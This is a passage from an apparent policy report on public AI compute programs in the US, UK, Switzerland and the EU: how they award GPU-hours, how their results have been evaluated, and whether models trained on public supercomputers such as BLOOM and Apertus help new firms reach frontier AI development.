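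Donors can also influence what researchers study. In 2025 NAIRR added a Deep Partnerships track, in which companies work closely with selected research teams. AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions* (2025) describes Microsoft's offer of up to $3.5 million in cloud credits for work on drug discovery, new materials and chip design. At $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, the full amount would buy between 1.2 and 2.3 million hours, which is large by NAIRR's standards. Microsoft chose the subjects, and a team that wanted to build a rival to Microsoft's AI products would have had to apply for something else.

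Another request that Michael and Middelkoop rate as excellent involves a less obvious form of dependence. The applicants run a public data service and want about $16,000 in credits to answer visitors' questions with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. That is a sensible use of public support, but the credits would pay for using an existing frontier model and wouldn't help anyone build a new one.

### From a pilot to a lasting program

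In September 2026 NSF chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center to lead the NAIRR Operations Center, with TACC as its partner. The Operations Center will gradually take over the work of the teams that ran the pilot.

NSF offered one award of up to $35 million in total for the center, according to its call for proposals, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025). The full award would average $7 million a year over five years. Tech Brew incorrectly reported the budget as $35 million a year for up to five years, which would make $175 million. NSF will review the center's performance after two years.

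NSF ruled out using the center's award to buy or run the hardware that researchers compute on, or to hold competitions to choose new machines. The center can make existing resources easier to find and use, which would help a scientist at a small college who has never applied for computing time. NAIRR's capacity will still depend on other NSF programs, other agencies and donors.

The $35 million award is firm, but a reported $400 million increase for NAIRR in 2026 is harder to trace and best ignored, because NSF's own documents make it very unlikely. In its budget request for that year, NSF undertakes to "continue to support" the pilot, which does not suggest an increase of more than ten times the operations center's five-year budget. The increase would also be over half of the $700 million that NSF spends each year on AI researchers and infrastructure, according to the Association of American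 Universities' *NSF Brief February 2026* (2026).

NSF has another $100 million for a related program, State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, which it announced in August 2026. In each hub, universities, local governments, companies and charities will pool their resources. Granted, a company that helps people find grants, expects about ten awards of $4 million to $12 million each over five years (*NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*, 2026). It also reports that NSF will pay for coordination and training while the hub members provide the computing. The program could therefore bring in new machines without buying many itself.

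NVIDIA has joined the hubs program and compares it to its partnership with the University of Florida, which began in 2020 and gives every public university in the state access to AI computing. That is a good model for spreading research access, but it may work against entry to frontier AI development, since ten regional clusters are less useful for one large training run than a single cluster of the same total size.

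Congress has not yet made NAIRR permanent. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Don Beyer, a Democrat, reintroduced the CREATE AI Act in March 2025 to write the program into law, and a bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill in 2026, according to MeriTalk. OpenMined's *Two Years In* explains that the 2025 version would let the program accept donations from companies and federal agencies. OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software, is a NAIRR partner.

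Until a bill passes, NAIRR's future depends on NSF's priorities and budget. The White House endorsed NAIRR in its 2025 AI Action Plan, but its 2027 budget request would cut NSF's budget by 54.7 percent, to $3.96 billion, according to AERA's *President's FY 2027 Budget Request Proposes Deep Cuts to Education Research*. Congress doesn't have to accept the cut, but NSF made the operations center's money conditional on available funds, and researchers also need grants to pay the people who would use the computing time.

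### New York and California

New York has committed more money to its own shared AI computing than NSF has to the operations center and the hubs together. In 2024 the state launched Empire AI, a consortium that buys its own machines and keeps them at the University at Buffalo. It started with more than $400 million, including up to $275 million from the state and the rest from universities and private donors. The machines are open to researchers at member institutions, which include Columbia, Cornell, New York University and the state and city university systems.

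Empire AI's members get a dedicated machine instead of a place in a national queue, but its eligibility rules are much narrower than NAIRR's. A professor in Ohio can't apply, and a New York start-up would normally need a partner at a member university. Empire AI may indirectly help entry to frontier AI development by training people who later found or join companies. NAIRR can do no more than that for most of its users.

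California did the reverse, passing a law before securing funding. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, mainly sets safety rules for frontier developers, but it also provides for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, preferably within the University of California. The law gives a consortium until January 1, 2027 to propose how the cluster should work, what it would cost and which users and projects it should support.

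CalCompute could be more open to companies than Empire AI, because one of its purposes is to widen access to computing for innovation as well as research. But the CalCompute law set no eligibility rules and provided no funding, and even its planning provisions take effect only when the legislature funds them.

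## Who gets computing time from the UK AI Research Resource

AIRR gives out time on machines that the government has bought, so it can offer one project far more than most NAIRR users receive. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funding body, runs most of the competitions jointly with a government department. UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* listed that department as DSIT when the largest competition was taking applications in mid-2026, but by the end of September the UK government listed the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) instead.

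### Routes and award sizes

Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists three routes for 2026: Gateway, Rapid Access and AI open access. Two earlier competitions offered mid-range awards. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers* sets out the terms of one, Innovator, and UKRI ran the other for AI in science.

| Route | Who could apply | GPU-hours per project | Time to use them | Total budget |
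|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers in universities, companies and other organisations | Up to 10,000 | 3 months | Rolling, depends on free capacity |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium firms registered in the UK | 20,000 | 3 months | Rolling |
| Innovator (late 2025) | Researchers in universities, companies and other organisations | 50,000 to 150,000 | 6 months | 2 million |
| AI for Science (before open access) | Researchers using AI in science | 200,000 to 1 million | 6 months | 8 million |
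| AI open access (mid-2026) | Researchers and AI developers in any sector | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | 8 million |

Gateway is for beginners and for people testing code before they ask for more time. According to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, one member of staff reads each application and checks whether the project uses AI in a new way, what it will produce, and whether it supports government priorities such as the industrial strategy. Every two weeks the staff sort the applications into three tiers and hand out whatever time is free. People who have never used AIRR get priority. If good applications request more hours than are available, UKRI decides partly by lottery.

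Rapid Access is quicker and less demanding because it is meant for firms developing a product they have not yet launched. UKRI checks only whether the project is in scope, whether AIRR would add value and whether there are any compliance concerns. It aims to give successful firms access within two weeks. A firm that has used more than 90 percent of its award can ask once for an extra 50 percent, which would bring its total to 30,000 GPU-hours. That is about 1 percent of the GPU-hours used in DeepSeek-V3's final training run.

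The large awards go to people with a track record. UKRI expected applicants for Innovator, one of these awards, to have already used a small award. If they had not, it withheld most of their computing time until they showed in the first month that their code worked at scale.

Each applicant to the open access call reviews up to five other applicants' proposals. These come from a separate pool, so a harsh score can't improve the reviewer's own ranking. UKRI rejects any applicant whose reviews are late. Reviewers look for ambition, ethical safeguards, a fit with the government's scientific priorities and proof that a lack of computing is holding the work back. UKRI gives time to the top tier first, then draws lots in the middle tier until the budget runs out. UKRI and BIST make the final decision.

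A start-up building a general-purpose language model could probably qualify for computing time. The priority fields are mostly scientific, such as fusion, materials and medicine, but one of them, AI for scientific discovery, includes new algorithms and the early development of AI products. The size and reliability of the award would be a bigger problem. Five awards of the maximum size would use most of the 8 million hours. If UKRI gave the whole budget to one team, it would allow about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP of training, or 2 percent of the compute used to train Grok 4.

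The maximum award of 1.4 million hours, spread over 12 months, is enough to run only about 160 chips continuously, or 3 percent of Isambard-AI. UKRI sets usage quotas during the project and can pause anyone's access for urgent national work. The lottery makes it even harder to plan a series of experiments around public awards. Training Grok 4 would take 250 times the largest award, and no route offers an amount between the two.

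### How Isambard-AI's time is divided

According to Olson, about three-quarters of Isambard-AI's time goes to academic research and about a quarter to companies, most of them small or medium-sized. A quarter of the machine's yearly maximum is 12 million GPU-hours, so the companies together share roughly what DeepSeek, by low estimates, may have needed to develop one model in 2024.

When Isambard-AI opened in July 2025, TechInformed reported that about 5 percent of its computing time was reserved for research at the University of Bristol, which runs the machine. That would be 2.4 million GPU-hours a year, more than any outside project can win in the open access call.

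Olson reports that the machine runs at more than 90 percent of capacity, with the rest left unused to keep queues short. For some projects, applicants have requested ten times the available computing time. Some of that excess may not reflect real need, since applicants have little reason to keep requests small when the time is free. But the high usage shows that recipients do use the time they are awarded.

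### The London Economics evaluation

The most thorough evidence on AIRR's users comes from an evaluation by London Economics, a consultancy, which BIST published in November 2026. Contracts Finder (2025), the government's register of public contracts, lists the evaluation at about £265,000, running from February 2025 to March 2026. The evaluators had to find out whether AIRR had improved access to computing and so led to more science, a more skilled workforce, wider use of AI and safer AI. The aims they assessed did not include creating new frontier developers.

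*The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) describes the evaluation as a study of AIRR's set-up and first phase of operation, including a survey of users. The timing limits what the evaluation could find, because regular users had the full Isambard-AI machine only from August 2025, about eight months before the contract ended. That is enough time to run experiments but rarely enough to build a company.

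London Economics counted 414 projects at 43 universities. Even if those projects had equally shared three-quarters of a full year on Isambard-AI, each would have received about 86,000 GPU-hours, or about 3 percent of the GPU-hours used for DeepSeek-V3's final run. About two-fifths of all users said AIRR had led to new products, services or other innovations, and the vast majority thought the benefits were worth the effort of getting access. The evaluators also found AIRR had improved the skills of the people who run the machines and made it easier for universities and companies to work together.

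They called the speed of the set-up "remarkable" for a public project. But Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the TOP500 ranking between November 2025 and November 2026, though it had lost no chips.

London Economics concluded that AIRR had enough capacity to meet demand in the period it studied, but McIntosh-Smith, one of the operators, told TechInformed in July 2025 that a first open call lasting a few weeks had drawn enough demand to fill the machine for a year. Both can be true, because people ask for time well before they use it, and some never use all of it. Laura Shemilt of the Rosalind Franklin Institute, whose team trains AI to trace structures in 3D images of the placenta, had used about 30 percent of a 13,000-hour award when the machine opened.

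London Economics warned that demand was starting to reach the system's capacity, particularly because Sovereign AI had begun giving computing time to start-ups.

### What users' answers show about entry

Olson reports that, in a separate survey in May 2026, 87 percent of Isambard-AI's users were doing work they could not have done without free access.

That strongly supports AIRR as a source of research access, and it is easy to believe because few university groups could pay for tens of thousands of GPU-hours from a normal grant. Jon Lees, who models human proteins at Bristol, told TechInformed that his work would otherwise have "cost us a fortune".

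But everyone who answered had won computing time, and many will want more, which gives them a reason to speak well of the program. The figure covers only users, so it leaves out rejected applicants, who could report whether they had given up, rented chips or moved abroad. And "could not have done the work" may cover anything from abandoning a project to running a smaller version a year later.

The two-fifths figure has a different weakness. "Innovations, products or services" covers both a better method for labelling medical images and a language model on sale to banks, so a firm could truthfully report one without having trained its own model.

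A survey would have to track companies after they leave AIRR to show that it helps new developers toward the frontier. At Isambard-AI's launch, David Hogan, a vice-president at Nvidia, described the hoped-for path, calling the machine "almost an incubator for AI" where people prove their models and then "scale up elsewhere". The 87 percent and two-fifths figures don't measure how many firms have gone on to scale up.

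UKRI could run a much better test because it awards some time by lottery among applications of similar quality. Evaluators could compare what the winners and losers had built, and how much money they had raised, two years later. Any large difference would probably be due to the computing time. These lotteries may include few companies, though, so it would take several rounds to get a clear answer.

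### Six pounds for every pound

Alongside the evaluation, BIST published a report on the economic return from public spending on AI computing. Its central estimate is £6 for every £1 spent, according to Salmon, who does not break the figure down by benefit. The estimate covers Britain's AI compute investments in general, so it is not a measured return on Isambard-AI.

Most of that return must also be a forecast, because AIRR had been in full operation for little more than a year. A sixfold return on Isambard-AI's lifetime cost of over £300 million would be about £1.8 billion. Much of that could come from one successful drug, one valuable company, or thousands of small productivity gains.

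The source of the estimated return matters more than its total in judging whether the program helps companies enter frontier AI development. A high return from medical research would justify buying more chips, but it wouldn't be evidence that they help anyone compete with OpenAI. The estimate also depends on how much of the work would have happened anyway. If a company uses free computing time in place of chips it would have rented, the public has paid the company's expenses, and the only gain is the company's savings.

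### How much of Britain's demand AIRR meets

In a third report, the consultancy Technopolis tries to measure how much AI computing Britain needs. Salmon cites two of its estimates, which are hard to reconcile: current demand is 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year, and national programs meet about 15 percent of British demand for advanced computing.

Isambard-AI's 48 million GPU-hours a year are 0.12 to 0.14 percent of the first figure. Fifteen percent would be 5 to 6 billion GPU-hours, which would take more than a hundred machines of its size. Britain's other public supercomputers provide nowhere near that much computing time.

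The most likely explanation is that the two figures measure different things. The 33 to 40 billion is a volume of computing. The 15 percent seems to come from a survey of where people do their work, where a student with a small award can easily count as much as a company with a huge cluster. If 15 users out of 100 each used 10,000 hours on a national machine, and the other 85 each used a million hours on private chips, the national machine would serve 15 percent of the users but supply less than 0.2 percent of the hours.

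The way the researchers found respondents would push the 15 percent up further. The study's questionnaire, Technopolis and London Economics' *UK High-Performance Computing for AI*, asked people how they used computing and what they expected to need. DSIT, which commissioned the work, sought volunteers through open invitations such as the *Call for input* from techUK, a trade body for technology companies. Technopolis warns that users of national facilities were probably overrepresented. Even so, almost half of the users relied on local or private clusters, and companies used commercial clouds heavily. National facilities accounted for just under a third of academic use.

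The volume figure also needs caution. Using 33 to 40 billion hours a year would take 3.8 to 4.6 million H100s running continuously, around a fifth of all the AI computing power that chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Britain has only about 3 percent of the world's economy. At the efficiency of OpenAI's data centres, the chips would draw 4 to 5 gigawatts, not far below the 6 gigawatts DSIT thought the country would need by 2030. The estimate may include computing that British users buy from data centres abroad, or computing they want but don't have. Even if it is several times too high, Isambard-AI's share is still below 1 percent.

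Technopolis expects demand to reach 1.1 trillion hours of computing time by 2031, about 30 times today's level. AIRR plans to expand only twentyfold, so it would meet an even smaller share of demand than it does now. Meeting all of it would take the equivalent of about 126 million H100s. That is more than anyone could supply, so the forecast is best read as a sign of rapid growth.

The study also used five years of publications to compare how academic fields were taking up AI. References to AI grew fastest in the arts and humanities, by more than 200 percent. Technopolis concluded that future demand would probably be "distributed, not concentrated in a small number of domains". If UKRI follows that advice, it will have to satisfy more kinds of users and will find it harder to reserve a large part of a machine for one model developer.

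### Free access or charging

In July 2025 McIntosh-Smith told TechInformed that the price for companies to use Isambard-AI would be about the same as for a public cloud service or lower, "but not so cheap that it distorts the market". By December 2026 the machine was still free to approved users, and he defended this to Olson on the grounds that charging would displace socially valuable projects.

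Free computing time is a substantial subsidy. At $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, a Gateway award is worth $15,000 to $30,000, and the largest open access award is worth $2.1 million to $4.2 million. If every user paid those hourly rates, the income would probably cover Isambard-AI's yearly cost.

Much of that income would come from other public budgets, however, because universities would pay with research grants. Charging only the companies would bring in perhaps $16 million to $32 million a year. It would also discourage inflated requests and stop the state from undercutting commercial cloud providers, some of which are British.

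McIntosh-Smith's argument is persuasive for academic work. Charging for computing time would favour the departments with the largest grants, and a study of a rare disease might lose out to a better-funded project of less value. The argument is weaker for companies, since a firm planning a commercial product can often raise money to rent chips.

Companies, unlike universities, already have to pay part of a project's cost, because the UK government limits the share that free computing can cover in order to comply with subsidy law. For a small firm, the limit is 70 percent for feasibility studies and industrial research and 45 percent for experimental development, the stage closest to a product. If the computing is valued at rental prices, a small firm that won 1.4 million GPU-hours for experimental development would have to spend about $2.6 million to $5.1 million of its own money on the project.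 Spending on software development and staff training counts toward that amount.

These limits make the large awards much less useful to a start-up with good engineers and no investors, the kind of newcomer that free computing is supposed to help. A firm that can find several million dollars usually has investors already. The award may give such a firm enough extra computing to train a better model, but it doesn't replace the first round of private funding.

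Charging the full market price would help new developers even less, because anyone able to pay it could rent the same chips from a cloud company without writing an application. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants governments to explore conditions for access, and repayment could instead be one of them. A firm could get its time free at first and repay some of the value if its product succeeds. That would keep the machine open to firms without money and let the public recover part of its spending.

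## What models have been trained on public machines

Since 2022, universities and companies have trained many general-purpose language models on public supercomputers. None was among the best in the world when it came out. The two best-documented models are BLOOM in France and Apertus in Switzerland. Apertus used far more computing than BLOOM, but it was much further behind the largest commercial training runs of its day.

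### BLOOM

BigScience, a collaboration of about a thousand researchers coordinated by the company Hugging Face, released BLOOM in July 2022. The model had 176 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3, and learned from text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. According to *BLOOM* (2022), the group trained it on Jean Zay, a supercomputer funded by the French government, in about three and a half months. The run used 384 Nvidia A100 GPUs and took 1.08 million GPU-hours.

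BLOOM's training text came to about 366 billion tokens, so the rule of thumb for training compute gives

6 × 176 × 10^9 × 366 × 10^9 ≈ 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

That was a little more than OpenAI used for GPT-3 two years earlier, and about 15 percent of what Google used for PaLM, the largest known training run at the time.

By later standards, BigScience used this compute inefficiently, because it trained BLOOM on only two tokens of text per parameter. In March 2022, the month BLOOM's training run began, researchers at DeepMind showed that training on about 20 tokens per parameter gives a better model for the same compute.

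### Apertus

Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built the Apertus models with CSCS, the national supercomputing centre, and released them in September 2025 in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues report in *Apertus* (2025) that they trained the models on 15 trillion tokens from 1,811 languages, with about 40 percent of the text not in English. They used only openly available text and left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling. They also applied the opt-outs of January 2025 to copies of the web that others had collected years before.

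The larger model ran on between 2,048 and 4,096 of the 10,752 GH200 chips in Alps, the Swiss national machine. It took about 6 million GPU-hours, which Isambard-AI could supply in six or seven weeks. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate the compute at 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, about twice that of DeepSeek-V3's final run. Together with the GPU-hours, this estimate implies utilisation of about 32 percent, which is normal for a large run.

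| | BLOOM | Apertus 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Released | July 2022 | September 2025 |
| Machine | Jean Zay, France | Alps, Switzerland |
| Chips used | 384 A100 | 2,048 to 4,096 GH200 |
| GPU-hours | 1.08 million | About 6 million |
| Parameters | 176 billion | 70 billion |
| Training text | 366 billion tokens | 15 trillion tokens |
| Training compute | 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Largest known run of the time | PaLM, 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP | Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
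| Share of that run's compute | 15% | 1.3% |

Apertus used 17 times as much compute as BLOOM. Over roughly the same three years, the largest known commercial run grew 200-fold.

*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Apertus team also had to adapt a machine that CSCS had built for many kinds of science. CSCS can move chips from one group of users to another by changing labels in software, and it lent the team extra chips to meet their release deadline. Each job on Alps has a time limit, so the training program saved its progress shortly before the limit and a new job continued from there. Early runs were slow and erratic until engineers moved the training data to faster storage and switched off a faulty feature of the chips' driver.

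Converting the text into tokens strained the shared storage, making it temporarily less available to other users. When researchers fetched files from huge numbers of websites to check for opt-outs, outside internet providers mistook the traffic for an attack. If they had blocked CSCS's addresses, unrelated scientific projects would have lost access to services they needed. Coles and colleagues present these lessons as a guide for other public centres.

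Hernández-Cano and colleagues also compared Apertus with other models, several of which were trained on public machines. The table gives two of their results. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, where guessing would score 25. The last column is the average score on six coding and mathematics tests.

| Model | Where its developers trained it | MMLU | Coding and maths |
|---|---|---|---|
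| Minerva 7B | Leonardo, Italy | 30.7 | 14.5 |
| Teuken 7B | JUWELS, Germany | 49.0 | 27.7 |
| Salamandra 7B | MareNostrum 5, Spain | 52.4 | 19.4 |
| Apertus 8B | Alps, Switzerland | 60.9 | 44.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta's clusters | 72.4 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | Alibaba's clusters | 79.1 | 68.8 |
| EuroLLM 22B (preview) | MareNostrum 5, Spain | 65.3 | 53.0 |
| Apertus 70B | Alps, Switzerland | 69.6 | 54.4 |
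| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta's clusters | 87.5 | 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Alibaba's clusters | 86.6 | 74.6 |

The most informative comparison is with Llama 3.3 70B, which has the same number of parameters as Apertus. Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, so the two models used nearly the same compute. Llama still scored 18 points higher on MMLU and 20 points higher on coding and mathematics, so a shortage of GPU-hours for the final run can't explain the gap.

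Several other things probably help explain Apertus's lower test scores. It was trained without some useful text because the Swiss team respected opt-outs, and part of its training went to languages that these tests don't cover. Most of its rivals had also gone through reinforcement learning, which Apertus had not. Meta could use a much larger 405-billion-parameter model to help improve its smaller ones. The Swiss team also had less computing time for experiments. EPFL's *Apertus* puts the computing behind Apertus and related specialised models at over 10 million GPU-hours. The main run may therefore have used more than half of the total, while final runs took between 10 and 23 percent of research spending at the three companies Denain and Wu studied. At those ratios, a run of 6 million hours would imply a total of 26 to 62 million, or between a quarter and two-thirds of a year of Alps's time.

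OpenAI reported MMLU scores of 70 for GPT-3.5 and 86 for GPT-4 in March 2023. The test conditions differed, but on this measure Apertus was about level with the best OpenAI model of late 2022. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, gave a more favorable estimate that at launch it was around two years behind the best American models (Ibrahim, 2026, *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*).

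ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS (2026) released version 1.5 of Apertus in July. It can interpret images and audio, and it reasons better than the original, though Artificialy told Ibrahim that it still trails other open models on tasks with many steps. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said in the announcement that Apertus was "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Apertus, the best-documented national model, is thus a clear success at below-frontier training.

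### The Allen Institute's open models

The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, releases its Olmo models with their data and code. Public money has supported this work only in part. The first model's experiments ran partly on LUMI, a European public supercomputer in Finland, according to the acknowledgements of *OLMo* (2024). The institute got access to LUMI through the chipmaker AMD and the Finnish computing centre CSC. In August 2025, NSF and Nvidia announced $152 million for the institute to build open models for science, of which NSF was to pay $75 million. NSF's share is more than twice the five-year budget of the NAIRR operations center, but it supports one developer rather than shared compute.

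*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes American models with up to 32 billion parameters, trained on up to 6 trillion tokens of text. Training the largest took at most about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, a sixth of the compute used for Apertus 70B. It still scored 77.9 on MMLU in tests by the Swiss Apertus team, eight points more than Apertus. Apertus scored slightly higher on a 15-language version of MMLU, because OLMo 2 was made mainly for English.

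The next generation shows roughly what a large public award could support. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days from the start of training to evaluation, on a dedicated cluster of 1,024 H100s. That is 1.38 million GPU-hours, almost exactly the size of the largest award in Britain's open access call. The model was among the best fully open models of its size. A British team with such an award could attempt something similar if Bristol let it use a thousand chips at once, but the award would not also cover preliminary experiments, and a failed run would end the project.

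### The EU's start-up competition

The EU has tested more directly whether public compute helps young companies. In its Large AI Grand Challenge, launched in November 2023, start-ups competed for time on European supercomputers. LUMI's website lists four winners from 94 proposals: Lingua Custodia of France, Unbabel of Portugal, Tilde of Latvia and Textgain of Belgium. They shared €1 million and 8 million GPU-hours on LUMI and Leonardo. CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced* also lists a fifth, Multiverse Computing of Spain, which received 800,000 hours on MareNostrum 5.

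Each company had a year to train a model with at least 30 billion parameters, and then had to release it for non-commercial use or publish its findings. If the first four companies split the 8 million hours equally, each had 2 million. On Leonardo's A100-generation chips, that provides about 9 × 10^23 FLOP at 40 percent utilisation, enough to train a 30-billion-parameter model on 5 trillion tokens. All 8 million hours would have provided less than 1 percent of the compute used to train Grok 4.

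The winners went in different directions:

- Tilde released TildeOpen in September 2025, a 30-billion-parameter model that it trained on LUMI for 34 European languages.
- Lingua Custodia renamed itself Dragon LLM and designed a new kind of model. The European Commission says the design handles long texts and uses less energy to run.
- Unbabel became part of TransPerfect, an American translation company, in 2025.
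- Multiverse raised about $215 million in June 2025, mainly for technology that compresses models other companies have trained.

Multiverse comes closest to the hoped-for path from public computing to private capital, but its investors funded a way to make existing models cheaper to run, not the training of a frontier model. The competition also favoured companies with specialised products in finance, translation and hate speech detection. Tilde met the requirements, and speakers of smaller languages gained a useful model, but none of these companies has become a frontier developer.

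EuroHPC JU lists two later awards on Leonardo in "node hours", but the unit is almost certainly GPU-hours. *Minerva v. 2* lists 7 million over a year for a new version of Italy's Minerva model, and *Velvet* lists 4 million over three months for another Italian family of models. According to *Three ways to share a QPU* (2026), Leonardo has 3,456 nodes with four Nvidia chips each, so the whole machine supplies about 7.5 million node-hours in three months. EuroHPC JU awards only half of that time, according to *LEONARDO* (2023), and 4 million node-hours for Velvet would have exceeded that half.

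Even so, 7 million GPU-hours on these chips would provide about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the compute of DeepSeek-V3's final run. Europe can evidently give one model project a large amount of compute, but a team also needs good data and experience to make use of it. The first Minerva scored 30.7 on MMLU, only a few points above guessing.

Britain has produced less so far. University College London's BritLLM project, now called UK-LLM, used Isambard-AI to produce a Welsh model in 2025, but it started from Nvidia's Nemotron model. Cosine's coding model and the EUROPA models are not out yet.

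### Did public compute launch Mistral?

Mistral, a French company, is the best candidate for a developer that began on a public machine and then attracted private money. It released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023, five months after its founding. In *Mistral 7B*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023) reported that the model beat Meta's Llama 2 13B, which is almost twice its size, on every test they ran. In the acknowledgements, they thank the operators of the Leonardo supercomputer for resources and help.

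The paper "Mistral 7B" also thanks CoreWeave, an American cloud company. CoreWeave says that quick access to a cluster of H100s, which are faster than Leonardo's chips, helped Mistral release the model so soon. CoreWeave has an interest in claiming credit, but Mistral did use both CoreWeave's cluster and Leonardo. Mistral has not published how much of the work it did on each.

Mistral raised €105 million in June 2023, three months before it had released anything. This timing is a bigger problem for the idea that a model trained on a public machine wins over investors. Mistral's founders had worked at Google DeepMind and at Meta, where two of them helped create the first Llama models. Investors were paying for the founders' experience at frontier companies.

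Mistral could also have afforded the computing. It has never said how many tokens it trained the model on, but 8 trillion would have been a great deal in 2023. By the rule of thumb, training on that many takes about 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 240,000 H100-hours at 40 percent utilisation. Even at $4 an hour, the run would have cost less than $1 million, under 1 percent of the money Mistral had just raised. If experiments had cost ten times as much as the run, most of that money would still have been unspent.

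H100s were scarce in 2023, and even companies with money could not always buy them quickly. Time on Leonardo may therefore have saved Mistral weeks or let it run more experiments, which matters to a start-up trying to release a model before its rivals. But given its founders and investors, Mistral would probably have entered the field with a similar model without public compute.

Private investors funded Mistral's later work. The company raised about €385 million in December 2023, around €600 million in June 2024 and €1.7 billion in September 2025, the last in a round led by the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. CoreWeave's *Mistral AI Unlocks 2.5x Faster Training Speeds With NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* describes how Mistral moved from rented H100s to two newer generations of Nvidia chips. Mistral is now Europe's best-known model developer, though its models have generally stayed behind the leading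 American ones.

Silo AI, a Finnish company, used LUMI, a public supercomputer, to train a series of open models, including Poro, which covers Finnish and English. AMD bought the company in 2024 for about $665 million. LUMI runs on AMD's chips, and few companies had as much experience training large language models on them. Using LUMI probably made Silo AI more valuable, although the company had also been selling AI consulting since 2017. The acquisition brought Silo AI's skills to an established chipmaker and did not create a new frontier developer.

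Unlike a company that has raised money, a research team that depends on public awards has to win a new one before it can plan its next model. One group developing multilingual models on Leonardo was applying for a new award as its current computing time ran out, according to its project description published by EuroHPC JU.

### How many notable models come from companies

Stanford's 2026 AI Index reports that companies produced more than 90 percent of notable models in 2025. That share depends on how Epoch AI, which supplies the list, defines "notable". Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) explains that a model qualifies if it meets any one of five criteria: many citations, a high training cost, significant use, the best performance on some task, or historical importance.

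This definition leaves out many of the models that public machines produce. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models likely to have used more than 10^23 FLOP, and counted only 156 of them as notable. BLOOM, Apertus and TildeOpen all exceed that level of compute, but a good model for Latvian or Romansh can be valuable to its users without meeting any of the criteria. The index also classifies models by who made them, so Mistral 7B would count as a company's model even if Mistral had trained all of it on Leonardo.

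The 90 percent figure therefore understates how much model-building happens on public machines. It is more accurate for frontier models, because a model that rivalled the best in the world would meet several of the criteria and Epoch AI would be unlikely to miss it.

### Open methods, trained people and smaller languages

A model that is years behind the frontier can still be useful to researchers if they know exactly how its makers trained it. The Apertus team tried to stop the model from reciting its training data word for word, which can breach copyright or privacy. During training, the software skipped some tokens in every passage when it measured the model's errors, so the model never learned the whole passage. To test this, the researchers inserted books from Project Gutenberg, an online library, into the training text up to 128 times. When they later gave Apertus the opening of a passage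 from one of these books, it continued the text no more accurately than it did for books it had never seen.

The method failed for some famous works, such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible. The web has many slightly different copies of them, and the software skipped different tokens in each copy, so the model could still learn the full text. An outsider could not have run this experiment on a commercial model, because it requires control over the training data. Anyone can now check or repeat it, since the team released its code, data-preparation scripts and intermediate versions of the model.

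Others have built on the model too. Ibrahim reports more than four million downloads, at least 70 outside deployments and over a hundred adapted versions. AI Singapore, a national research program, used Apertus for a model of Southeast Asian languages because it could find out exactly what the training data contained. Researchers at EPFL have made a medical version. Downloads are weak evidence of actual use, though. Liip, a Zurich agency that tested Apertus for answering citizens' questions, had not yet used it in any client's project.

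People who train these models learn skills that are otherwise hard to acquire outside a large company. Hernández-Cano and colleagues list about a hundred contributors and advisers. *Compliant by design*, from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), counts training specialists among the project's main purposes and notes that few students anywhere get to work on a modern AI model.

Smaller languages gain the most directly, because companies have little commercial reason to serve them. Romansh has only tens of thousands of speakers, and Apertus translated between German and six written forms of it better than Llama 3.3 70B. *Lia Rumantscha*, an October 2026 article on the Swiss media site persoenlich.com, reports that Apertus has since improved markedly, with help from a translation system built by the main Romansh language organisation. The canton of Ticino is moving its automatic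 translation of official documents to Apertus, which it can run without sending residents' personal data to a commercial provider.

The advantage doesn't extend to all languages. On the 15-language version of MMLU, Apertus 70B scored 62.7, while Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B both scored about 78. For widely spoken languages, users who need a more capable model can download one from a company. Apertus also takes up a significant share of Switzerland's public computing, and its community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, acknowledged to Ibrahim that not everyone agrees with that allocation.

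## Whether competitions for public compute counter champion backing or extend it

The disagreement over how much of Alps to use for Apertus can arise on any shared machine, because a machine supplies a fixed number of GPU-hours a year. Dividing those hours among many projects leaves none with enough to train a large model, but giving most of them to one developer means favoring a single developer, as champion-focused policy does.

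### What each project gets

At full capacity and 40 percent utilisation, Isambard-AI can do about 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP of training in a year. The table divides that equally among different numbers of projects. London Economics counted 414 projects on the UK resource, so the first row is close to the present situation.

| Projects sharing the year | GPU-hours each | FLOP each | Comparable final training run |
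|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | About 120,000 | 1.7 × 10^23 | Less than half of BLOOM |
| 48 | 1 million | 1.4 × 10^24 | Slightly more than the largest OLMo 2 model |
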